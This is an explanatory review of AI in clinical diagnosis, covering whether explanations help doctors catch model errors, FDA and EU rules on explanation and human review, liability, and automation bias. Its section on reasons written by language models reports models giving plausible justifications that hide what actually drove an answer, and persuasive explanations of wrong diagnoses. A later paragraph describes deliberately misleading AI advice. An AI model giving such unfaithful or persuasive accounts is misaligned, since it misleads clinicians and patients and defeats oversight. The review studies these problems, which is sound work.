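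AI could greatly reduce the amount of human reading in breast screening. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which sorting by AI score could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms AI marked normal in PRAIM, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled.

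Both estimates count only detected cancers. In PRAIM, many readers of the marked mammograms could see the mark, so cancers that they and the software both missed aren't counted. Before a programme stops reading confident cases, it should have radiologists read a large random sample of them without seeing the software's answer, and follow the women for interval cancers. It should keep sampling afterwards, because once nobody reads those mammograms, a new fault in the model's confident answers could go unnoticed until the cancers cause symptoms.

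## Giving the human checker explanations that expose errors

People in the advisory set-up can accept the model's output when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance). Both mistakes were common in Berger and colleagues' datasets.

If an explanation leads people to accept more of the right outputs and also more of the wrong ones, it has only made the model more persuasive. To catch mistakes, a checker needs an explanation that has visible flaws when the output is wrong but not when it is right. Average accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation exposes errors or only persuades, because persuading people to follow a mostly accurate model also raises their average.

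### Making an answer cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the model's answer. Suppose a program names the exit of a maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. If it instead lists the features of the maze that most affected its answer, the person still has to solve the maze to check the answer.

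Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. They varied the difficulty of the mazes and explanations, and the reward for a correct answer. According to *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures*, people overcame overreliance when the explanation was simpler than the task or when they earned money for being right. Explanations as complicated as the task didn't help. People seem to weigh whether checking is worth the effort, so a designer can get them to check more by making it easier.

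Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of a model's flags are wrong and a radiologist has one hour to check them. If she reads each scan from scratch in five minutes, she checks 12 flags, of which about 1.2 are wrong. If each flag comes with the position of a nodule that she can judge in 30 seconds, she checks 120 flags, of which 12 are wrong. Even if she recognises only half of those errors, she catches five times as many as she could by reading each scan from scratch.

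| What the checker sees | How to check it | What the checker finds if the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A heatmap covering much of one lung | Search the lung as if there were no heatmap | Often nothing unusual about the heatmap |
| "8 mm nodule, right upper lobe, slice 112" | Open the slice and measure | No nodule, or a blood vessel |
| "Allergic to penicillin", with a quoted line from the record | Find the line and read around it | No such line, or a line about the patient's mother |
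| "No nodule found" | Read the whole scan | A nodule, but only after a full search |

A heatmap can look sensible without containing any information about the patient. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an audit by the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad that compared chest X-ray heatmaps from four models with radiologists' markings. In typical cases, the heatmaps were no more accurate than simple templates of where each abnormality usually occurs. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, located the finding in a way that depended on the image, but only in atypical cases. Radiologists also rated the heatmaps for 124 cases, and their ratings differed from the automatic scores. They could find a broad, clinically plausible heatmap more convincing than a precise one.

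The last row of the table is a problem for every kind of explanation. A checker can test a claim that something is present by looking where the explanation points, but has to look everywhere to test a claim that nothing is there. Explanations that point to a finding can therefore make false alarms much easier to catch, while leaving missed cases about as hard to catch as before.

### Experiments with doctors

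*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether heatmaps would warn clinicians about a faulty model. In the study, 457 American clinicians reviewed written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without a model. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, but the difference between those two drops could be due to chance.

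Some of those heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease. A clinician could take that as a warning only if they knew roughly what a sound model's heatmap would look like, and few clinicians know this.

In a 2024 study of 116 dermatologists, Chanda and colleagues found that adding explanations to an AI raised the dermatologists' confidence and trust, but not their accuracy in diagnosing melanoma. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 eye-tracking study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, found that explanations raised accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless lesions, by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI that gave none. When the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, their eyes paused on the screen more often, which suggests that checking took effort.

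Averages can hide large differences in how explanations affect people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a model that estimates fetal age from an ultrasound image and explains its estimate by comparing the image with typical ones. The explanations increased clinicians' confidence but not their reliance on the model, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them.

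*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) tested more than 300 medical professionals on six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and electrocardiograms. The professionals judged each case before seeing the AI's advice. The advice improved their accuracy by only 2 points, and well under half of their responses to it counted as appropriate. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

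### Annotated brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes the most recent large result, a trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in head scans. Each reviewed 50 scans under three conditions: without AI, with only the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

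When the AI was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with the annotated advice. This comparison combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the annotations. It also leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether annotations helped anyone notice an error.

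Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) seem to describe the same trial in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They report that annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly in difficult cases with a bleed. This fits the idea that annotations help by making an answer easy to check, because a scan without a bleed has nothing to annotate.

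The finding that underreliance did more harm than overreliance should be read with care, because the AI gave right advice on 40 of the 50 scans. A clinician who rejected 15% of the right advice and accepted 40% of the wrong advice would make 6 mistakes through underreliance and 4 through overreliance, despite being much worse at spotting the AI's errors than at recognising its correct answers. The more accurate the AI is, the more underreliance will look like the main problem when mistakes are counted this way. A hospital that keeps a person in the process to catch the AI's errors should care most about the 10 scans where the AI was wrong.

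Clinicians read 1.8 seconds faster with correct, annotated advice than without AI, a difference that chance could explain. Yesil attributes the lack of a clear time saving to the work of verifying the marked features. If so, the clinicians were using the annotations properly, and a hospital shouldn't buy them to speed up reading.

### Estimating how much an explanation could add

Experiments with doctors are expensive, so it helps to know beforehand whether an explanation could improve their decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this. The designer first states what the person must decide, what the truth could be, and how good each decision would be in each case.

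In their biopsy example, performing a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not performing one scores a fixed ε between 0 and 1. A biopsy is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above ε, so choosing ε sets the threshold.

The method then compares average scores:

$$\text{most that the information could add} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

$$\text{room left for improvement} = R_X - R_H$$

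$$\text{actual effect of the explanation} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

Here *R*_∅ is the best score for someone who knows only how common the disease is, and *R*_X is the best score for an ideal reasoner who uses all the information about each patient. *R*_H is the best score such a reasoner could get from the doctors' unexplained decisions alone. The two *B* scores are the ones doctors actually achieve with and without the explanation, and only these need an experiment with explanations.

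Suppose half of a clinic's patients with a suspicious nodule have cancer, and doctors are scored by the share of their decisions that are correct. Guessing would score 50%. If an ideal reasoner could score 80% using the available information, that information can add at most 30 points. Doctors who see the model's output without an explanation already score 72%, and their mistakes are equally common among patients with and without cancer. An explanation could therefore add at most 8 points, so one that raises the doctors' score to 74% achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. If the doctors had started at 79%, an explanation could add at most 1 point, and the clinic would have little reason to test one.

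Guo and colleagues also prove that a post-hoc explanation gives the ideal reasoner no new information, because the software calculates it from the patient's data and the model's output, which the ideal reasoner already has. A post-hoc explanation can therefore only help people to use evidence they have overlooked or misread, as a second look at the scan might.

The method explains the results of two earlier experiments well. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Guo and colleagues calculated that the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions had not already captured, and the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 points and +1. In the other, people looked for deceptive hotel reviews:

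| Explanation shown with the model's answer | Gain in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Words that mattered to the model | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Similar reviews | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Randomly chosen words | 7 (3 to 10) |

Highlighting random words can't help anyone check an answer. The 7-point gain most likely occurred because the highlighting made people more willing to follow the model, which was much better than they were at this task. Most of the gain from the genuine highlighting may have the same cause. The method uses average scores, so it can show that there is room for improvement but not whether an explanation will improve results by exposing errors or by persuading people.

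It also has practical limits. With images, an analyst has to group similar cases before estimating *R*_X, or the ideal reasoner will seem perfect. In Guo and colleagues' medical example, the "human" decisions come from a rule applied to written radiology reports. They estimate that information about the patients could add about 0.12 to the score, and that almost all of this gain remained after accounting for those decisions. Real doctors deciding about a biopsy would probably have used more of that information.

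Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld about verifiability, arguing that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer. For example, a sign that the model is unreliable can prompt a doctor to use what she learned from examining the patient. This is a fair objection to treating verifiability as a strict requirement, but a doctor who knows that an output is doubtful still needs a way to check it, such as a pointer to the evidence.

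Experiments across many fields give little reason to expect explanations to help by default. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of them with explanations, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. It generates these reasons as further text that fits the case and the answer, and they may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that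 almost never mentioned the pattern.

Sometimes the written reasons come from a different model than the diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an image classifier to diagnose skin conditions and GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to explain the classifier's predictions. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's reasons. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma.

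*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The 623 participants had no medical training. Each judged whether 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier classified 10 of the 12 images correctly. The table shows how much its help changed the participants' accuracy.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
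|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. That is the pattern of persuasion. Written reasons still gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for other models, written reasons would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time:

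$$4.8\,a > 6.5\,(1-a),\quad\text{so}\quad a > \frac{6.5}{11.3}\approx 58\%$$

A company that measured only average accuracy would therefore choose the written reasons for almost any usable model, and its customers would become worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they had to name the condition. Wrong AI predictions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. But their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose. If the cases with wrong predictions were as hard as the others, the physicians would have got only about 44 of roughly 380 right without AI. Xu and colleagues have better evidence that expertise protects people, since medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

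*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), MIT's account of the study, says the clinicians performed best when the AI gave only a prediction. Their accuracy rose 8.1 points less with written reasons, but chance could explain that difference. With written reasons, the clinicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. This is useful because a clinician who knows she is unsure can order another test.

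The format of the reasons matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats of language-model output for physicians diagnosing radiology cases. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and helped physicians judge when to rely on the advice. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors often use, made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Perhaps they could check the claim in each reasoning step against the images, whereas a list only gave the names of diseases.

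This suggests that an explanation can help a checker even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If the explanation describes fluid at the base of the left lung, a radiologist can look for it. But it is a mistake to treat the explanation as evidence about the model, for example by assuming that the model measured a mole's border because the explanation mentions one. An engineer looking for faults in the model does need an accurate account of its calculation.

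Expertise may not protect doctors from advice designed to mislead them. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read written cases from neurological intensive care, with AI advice attached. When the advice steered them towards a harmful choice, they made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when it did not. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. The rate in a real ward could be lower, because doctors there can examine the patient.

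Citations are easier to check than reasons. If a model writes that a patient's potassium was 6.1 and cites the laboratory report of 3 March, a nurse can open the report, but nobody can look up a sentence such as "the overall picture suggests sepsis" in the same way. Software can do the first part of the check by searching the record for the exact quotation and rejecting the output if it isn't there. A person then reads the surrounding text, because a genuine quotation may be out of date or may not support the claim.

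Citations can also mislead, because they show only what the model quotes. A model could correctly cite a penicillin allergy from 2019 and leave out the 2024 test that ruled it out. The checker should therefore be able to search the whole record, and the designer could also require the model to cite the best evidence against its answer. In Ahuja's tests on financial documents, asking a model for citations and confidence ratings halved the share of answers that people had to inspect, but both were introduced together, so the effect of the citations alone is unknown.

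### A test with known errors

A hospital can find out for itself whether an explanation exposes errors, by mixing known errors into a set of past cases and recording which outputs its staff accept:

1. Collect past cases for which a biopsy, a laboratory test or later follow-up has established the truth, and run the model on them.
2. Choose a set in which about 20% of the outputs are wrong. Use the model's real mistakes, with the explanations that the software really produces for them, and include both false alarms and missed cases.
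3. Have each reader judge every case without AI, with the bare output, and with the output plus the explanation. Leave at least a month between rounds and vary the order of the conditions.
4. Don't tell the readers how many outputs are wrong.
5. Work out the share of right outputs and the share of wrong outputs that they accept, separately for each condition.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a small test along these lines, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without an AI's annotations. In ten cases, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The readers didn't know the mix of cases. Before the test, the researchers showed them five sample cases, all of which the AI had got right, to build their trust. A hospital that wants to know how its staff normally behave should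 leave that step out or include an error among the samples.

The order of the conditions matters because readers improve with practice and may remember cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart. If all readers follow the same order, any effect of practice is mixed with the effect of the heatmaps. Gaube and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order.

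The next table uses invented results. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, where rejecting a wrong output means giving the right answer, the readers' accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)(1-A_{\text{wrong}})$$

where *a* is the model's accuracy, and the two *A* terms are the shares of right and wrong outputs that readers accept.

| | Bare output | With heatmap | With pointer to the evidence |
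|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Readers' accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| Readers' accuracy if the model is right 95% of the time | 78.5% | 87.5% | 84.3% |

The heatmap raises accuracy in both rows but makes readers worse at catching errors. With the more accurate model, accuracy is higher with the heatmap than with the pointer. A hospital shouldn't choose the heatmap for that reason, because accepting every output without a human check would give 95% accuracy. If only average accuracy matters, the readers do harm in every column. The pointer is clearly better if the hospital keeps readers to catch errors, because they let through half as many wrong outputs with it as with the heatmap.

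Adding a condition with a fake explanation, such as another patient's heatmap, would show how much of any change comes from persuasion. If staff accept as many outputs with the fake heatmap as with the real one, they aren't using the heatmap's content.

The unaided readings are necessary because a reader who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. If half the readers miss a faint bleed without AI and half also accept the model's wrong "no bleed", the model may not have misled anyone. The cases to examine most closely are those a reader got right alone but wrong with the explanation.

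The hospital needs about 93 judgements of wrong outputs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in how often readers accept them. This assumes the judgements are independent, but several will come from the same reader or concern the same scan, so twice as many would be safer. Ten readers judging 20 wrong outputs would provide 200. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, finding 20 mistakes takes about 400 past cases. Because a pointer could help readers catch false alarms but not missed cases, the hospital should look at the two separately, which requires more of each.

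Asking staff whether they find the explanations helpful cannot replace this test. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions about graphs from highlighted regions. The highlighting overlapped the region the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but their ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Some people predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

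If no explanation makes staff less likely to accept wrong outputs, the hospital should show them the output alone and spend the money on a confirmatory test or a reader who judges the case independently.

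## Meeting the legal rules on explanation and human review

The rules on explanation and human review in the United States and the European Union do not ban opaque models. In the United States, some software can avoid device regulation if doctors can review the basis of its advice. The European Union requires companies to inform users and let people overrule the system, and for one use it requires two people to confirm the system's answer.

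### Two routes in the United States

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on this exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
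2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a radiologist's report.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without directing the decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

If medical software fails any of these criteria, FDA regulates it as a device, and the company usually needs FDA's authorisation to sell it. The two routes roughly match the two positions on explanation. On the exempt route, the company shows doctors the grounds for the software's advice, and FDA doesn't review the product. On the device route, the company gives FDA evidence about the product and doesn't have to meet the fourth criterion.

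Software can meet the fourth criterion without an interpretable model. FDA (2026) recommends that companies describe the inputs, the general method, the development data and the validation results in plain language, and tell the doctor if anything is missing from the patient's record. It lists "AI/ML techniques" as one possible method. But it also says doctors should understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

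One of FDA's examples is a program that uses a woman's medical record, including her latest mammography report, to suggest follow-up. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision is not urgent. FDA would still regulate it as a device because the company hasn't properly disclosed the inputs or explained how independent the development and validation data were, and because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation. Better documents would solve the first two problems. The third is harder to solve for an opaque model, and it is unclear from the guidance whether a post-hoc list of influential variables would be enough. Such a list may not match what the model did, so it would be a poor basis for a doctor's review.

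Software for urgent decisions counts as a medical device even when it explains its recommendations, because the FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for them. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if its formula is short enough to follow.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unusual that FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. The main changes were:

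| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list | A device | Fails the third criterion, but FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | A device | FDA won't enforce the device rules for some scores |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third criterion | Fail the fourth criterion |
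| Description of the method | Detailed | A summary suited to the user, with the most important information first |

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) treats software that gives a single recommendation as potentially exempt, but the FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules against it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can withdraw that promise. Software that a hospital already uses could therefore need authorisation, even if neither the software nor the statute has changed.

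The new policy on risk scores is also narrow. FDA would not enforce the rules against software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted problems in the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance. FDA accepts a forecast of complications 90 days after a lung transplant, but gives no cut-off between 24 hours and 90 days. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the meaning of "time-critical" among the questions FDA left open.

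On 29 January, FDA replaced the new guidance with a version that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, which it described as a minor correction. FDA probably removed the reference that Gonzalez and Newberger had noticed remained under the third criterion in the 6 January text. The correction makes little practical difference, because software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth criterion.

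FDA's treatment of images did not change. Software that measures, marks or classifies anything in a medical image is a device, and an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. FDA does not enforce the device rules for a program that uses a radiologist's written findings to propose a diagnosis, unless the program also analyses the image. Making an image model interpretable doesn't exempt it from the device rules, because it still fails the first criterion by analysing images.

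### The EU's duties on information and oversight

The EU's AI Act sets duties for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The second is systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and sorting emergency calls.

Article 13 requires companies to make a system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the instructions must state the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. They have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". An opaque model can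 therefore probably comply if its instructions make clear what a score means and how far to trust it, though someone could argue that a doctor can't interpret a score without knowing what produced it.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to overreliance, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article does not require a person to review every output or to judge the case before seeing the output. An ordinary advisory set-up could therefore comply even if its reviewers catch few errors.

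The Act's text also does not make clear whether a breast-screening programme could stop having radiologists read mammograms that software marks as normal. Staff could still have the power to override any result, but they would have no reason to use it for a mammogram that nobody had looked at.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the original dates for both groups.

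| Duties under Articles 13 and 14 | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

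The duties may also shrink before they apply to medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can limit Articles 13 and 14 in those areas. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the list of product laws in Annex I. If medical devices moved to the other part of that list, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, argues in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that such a move would have made no difference to developers, because the same requirements would have entered the device rules.

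### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system and the decision significantly harms their health, safety or rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to Buijsman's proposal that only the decision needs an explanation, not the model.

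The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A patient whose scan goes through an AI medical device therefore has no claim under it. Someone might have a claim if an AI system gave their emergency call low priority. So might a patient who was not given a donated liver, if allocating livers counts as a public authority deciding who is eligible for healthcare.

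It is also unclear when the right begins. The 2026 regulation postponed the duties on companies and users but not Article 86, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until 2 December 2027. A court may have to decide whether anyone can use the right before then.

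### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before an organisation acts on it, but the rule does not require an explanation. The system's logs must record who checked the match. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller's face with their passport.

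Such a rule makes sense here because a person can compare two faces without knowing how the software matched them. But both people look at the same images, so their checks add no new evidence. Suppose a system produces 100 matches, of which 80 are wrong, and each checker wrongly confirms 10% of the wrong matches and wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones. One checker would confirm 8 wrong matches and 18 right ones. If the two checkers' errors were independent, both would confirm about 1 wrong match and 16 right ones. If the same lookalikes fooled both checkers, they would still confirm 8 wrong matches.

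The word "separately" suggests independent judgements, but the article doesn't explicitly forbid the second person from seeing the first person's answer. An organisation that wants the full benefit of a second check should hide the first answer from the second person. The rule also doesn't cover people whom the system fails to match.

The one exception is that EU or national lawmakers can remove the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. Police and border agencies are likely to be major users of these systems, so the exception could cover many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

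### What a company must explain about an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person gives explicit consent. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

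A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that made the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

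The Court also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell an applicant that it refused her because of two unpaid bills and would have accepted her with one. Even if the model is opaque, the company can find out what would have happened with one unpaid bill by running the model again with that change. The applicant could then check whether both bills were unpaid.

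This method is limited because many different changes could reverse a refusal and the company can choose which to mention. It is also unclear whether a few such examples describe the procedure "actually applied". A post-hoc explanation that only approximates the model, such as one from LIME, may not meet that requirement. An interpretable model makes compliance much easier, because the company can show the applicant the calculation.

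The rule also depends on whether a person really made the decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. A decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 when an employee routinely approves what the score indicates. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU institutions were still negotiating proposed changes to the GDPR when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026.

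### One X-ray model under both systems

Suppose a company sells an opaque model that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis. As in Tondo, everyone who scores 28 or more gives a sputum sample, and everyone else goes home unless they have symptoms.

In the United States, the model fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, so the company needs FDA authorisation. In the EU, the model is a medical device, and it is also a high-risk system if an outside body must assess it. Team-NB expects one integrated assessment to cover both sets of rules. From 2 August 2028, the company would have to warn users in the instructions about known weaknesses, such as extra false alarms among older people.

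Whether the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies depends on how significantly the score affects people. Sending someone for a sputum test may not be significant enough, but automatically clearing someone could be, because a person with tuberculosis might go home untreated. If the rule applies, the hospital will generally need explicit consent or a specific legal basis, because an X-ray is health data.

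A patient could then ask for an explanation. The hospital could tell him that the model used only his X-ray and gave it a score of 24, and that the threshold for referral is 28. That would describe the procedure but not how the network turned his X-ray into a 24. Telling him which pixels would have changed the score wouldn't help him much either. The Austrian case concerned a credit score, so it doesn't settle how much a hospital must explain about an image.

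The hospital could change the arrangement in several ways:

| Change | FDA | AI Act | GDPR rule on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a heatmap | Still a device | Still high-risk | May not show the procedure actually applied |
| Use an interpretable image model | Still a device | Still high-risk | Easier to explain the score |
| Have a radiologist judge every X-ray and decide | Still a device | Still high-risk, but with stronger oversight | Probably doesn't apply |
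| Require a positive sputum test before treatment | Still a device | Still high-risk | Treatment is less likely to count as automated, but clearing people still may |
| Use software that reads only the radiologist's report | May be exempt | Probably still high-risk | Depends on who decides |

Explanations and human checks can therefore help with European duties, but they don't remove an image model from device regulation in either system.

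### Who is liable when the decision is wrong

These rules do not determine who pays compensation when a wrong decision harms a patient. If a doctor follows a wrong output, the patient might sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, the company for a defective product, or all of them. If the doctor overrides a correct output, the claim would usually be against the doctor or hospital, and the recorded output could be strong evidence for the patient.

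Broadly, negligence depends on whether the doctor acted as a competent colleague would have with the same information. She isn't automatically negligent if she overrides a correct output, or excused if she follows a wrong one. It is much less settled what a competent doctor should do with an output whose reasoning she can't examine. A doctor who recorded her own judgement before seeing the output can at least show what she based it on. In an advisory set-up, the record may show only that she accepted or rejected the output.

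American malpractice claims mostly fall under state law. The Supreme Court has held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that went through FDA's full approval process, but it allowed claims over a device that FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. FDA cleared most AI devices this way, so their makers have less protection, though courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The maker of exempt software could also argue that it designed the software so that doctors would not rely primarily on it, which would shift more of the blame to the doctor.

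The EU's 2024 product liability directive confirms that software is a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. This should help patients harmed by an opaque model, but only in claims against the manufacturer and other companies in the supply chain. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so courts still decide under national law whether a doctor was at fault.

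A hospital can settle part of this in advance. Its contract can state whether the company will cover claims arising from the model's errors, and its insurer can confirm that the policy covers the way staff actually use the model. If the company's instructions require a radiologist to review every output and the hospital skips that step to save time, the hospital may lose both protections.

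## Keeping the human check effective in daily use

A check that works at launch can stop working later, even if a person still signs off every case. Reviewers may start to follow the model's mistakes or put in less effort. They may ignore a model that is better than they are, or lose the skill they need to check it. Testing before launch can't rule these problems out, because people's habits change as they get used to a model.

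### Reviewers who follow wrong suggestions

People tend to favour suggestions from automated systems, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

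| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The gap may overstate the bias, because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions could have been harder to rate. The ten right suggestions at the start may also have built trust.

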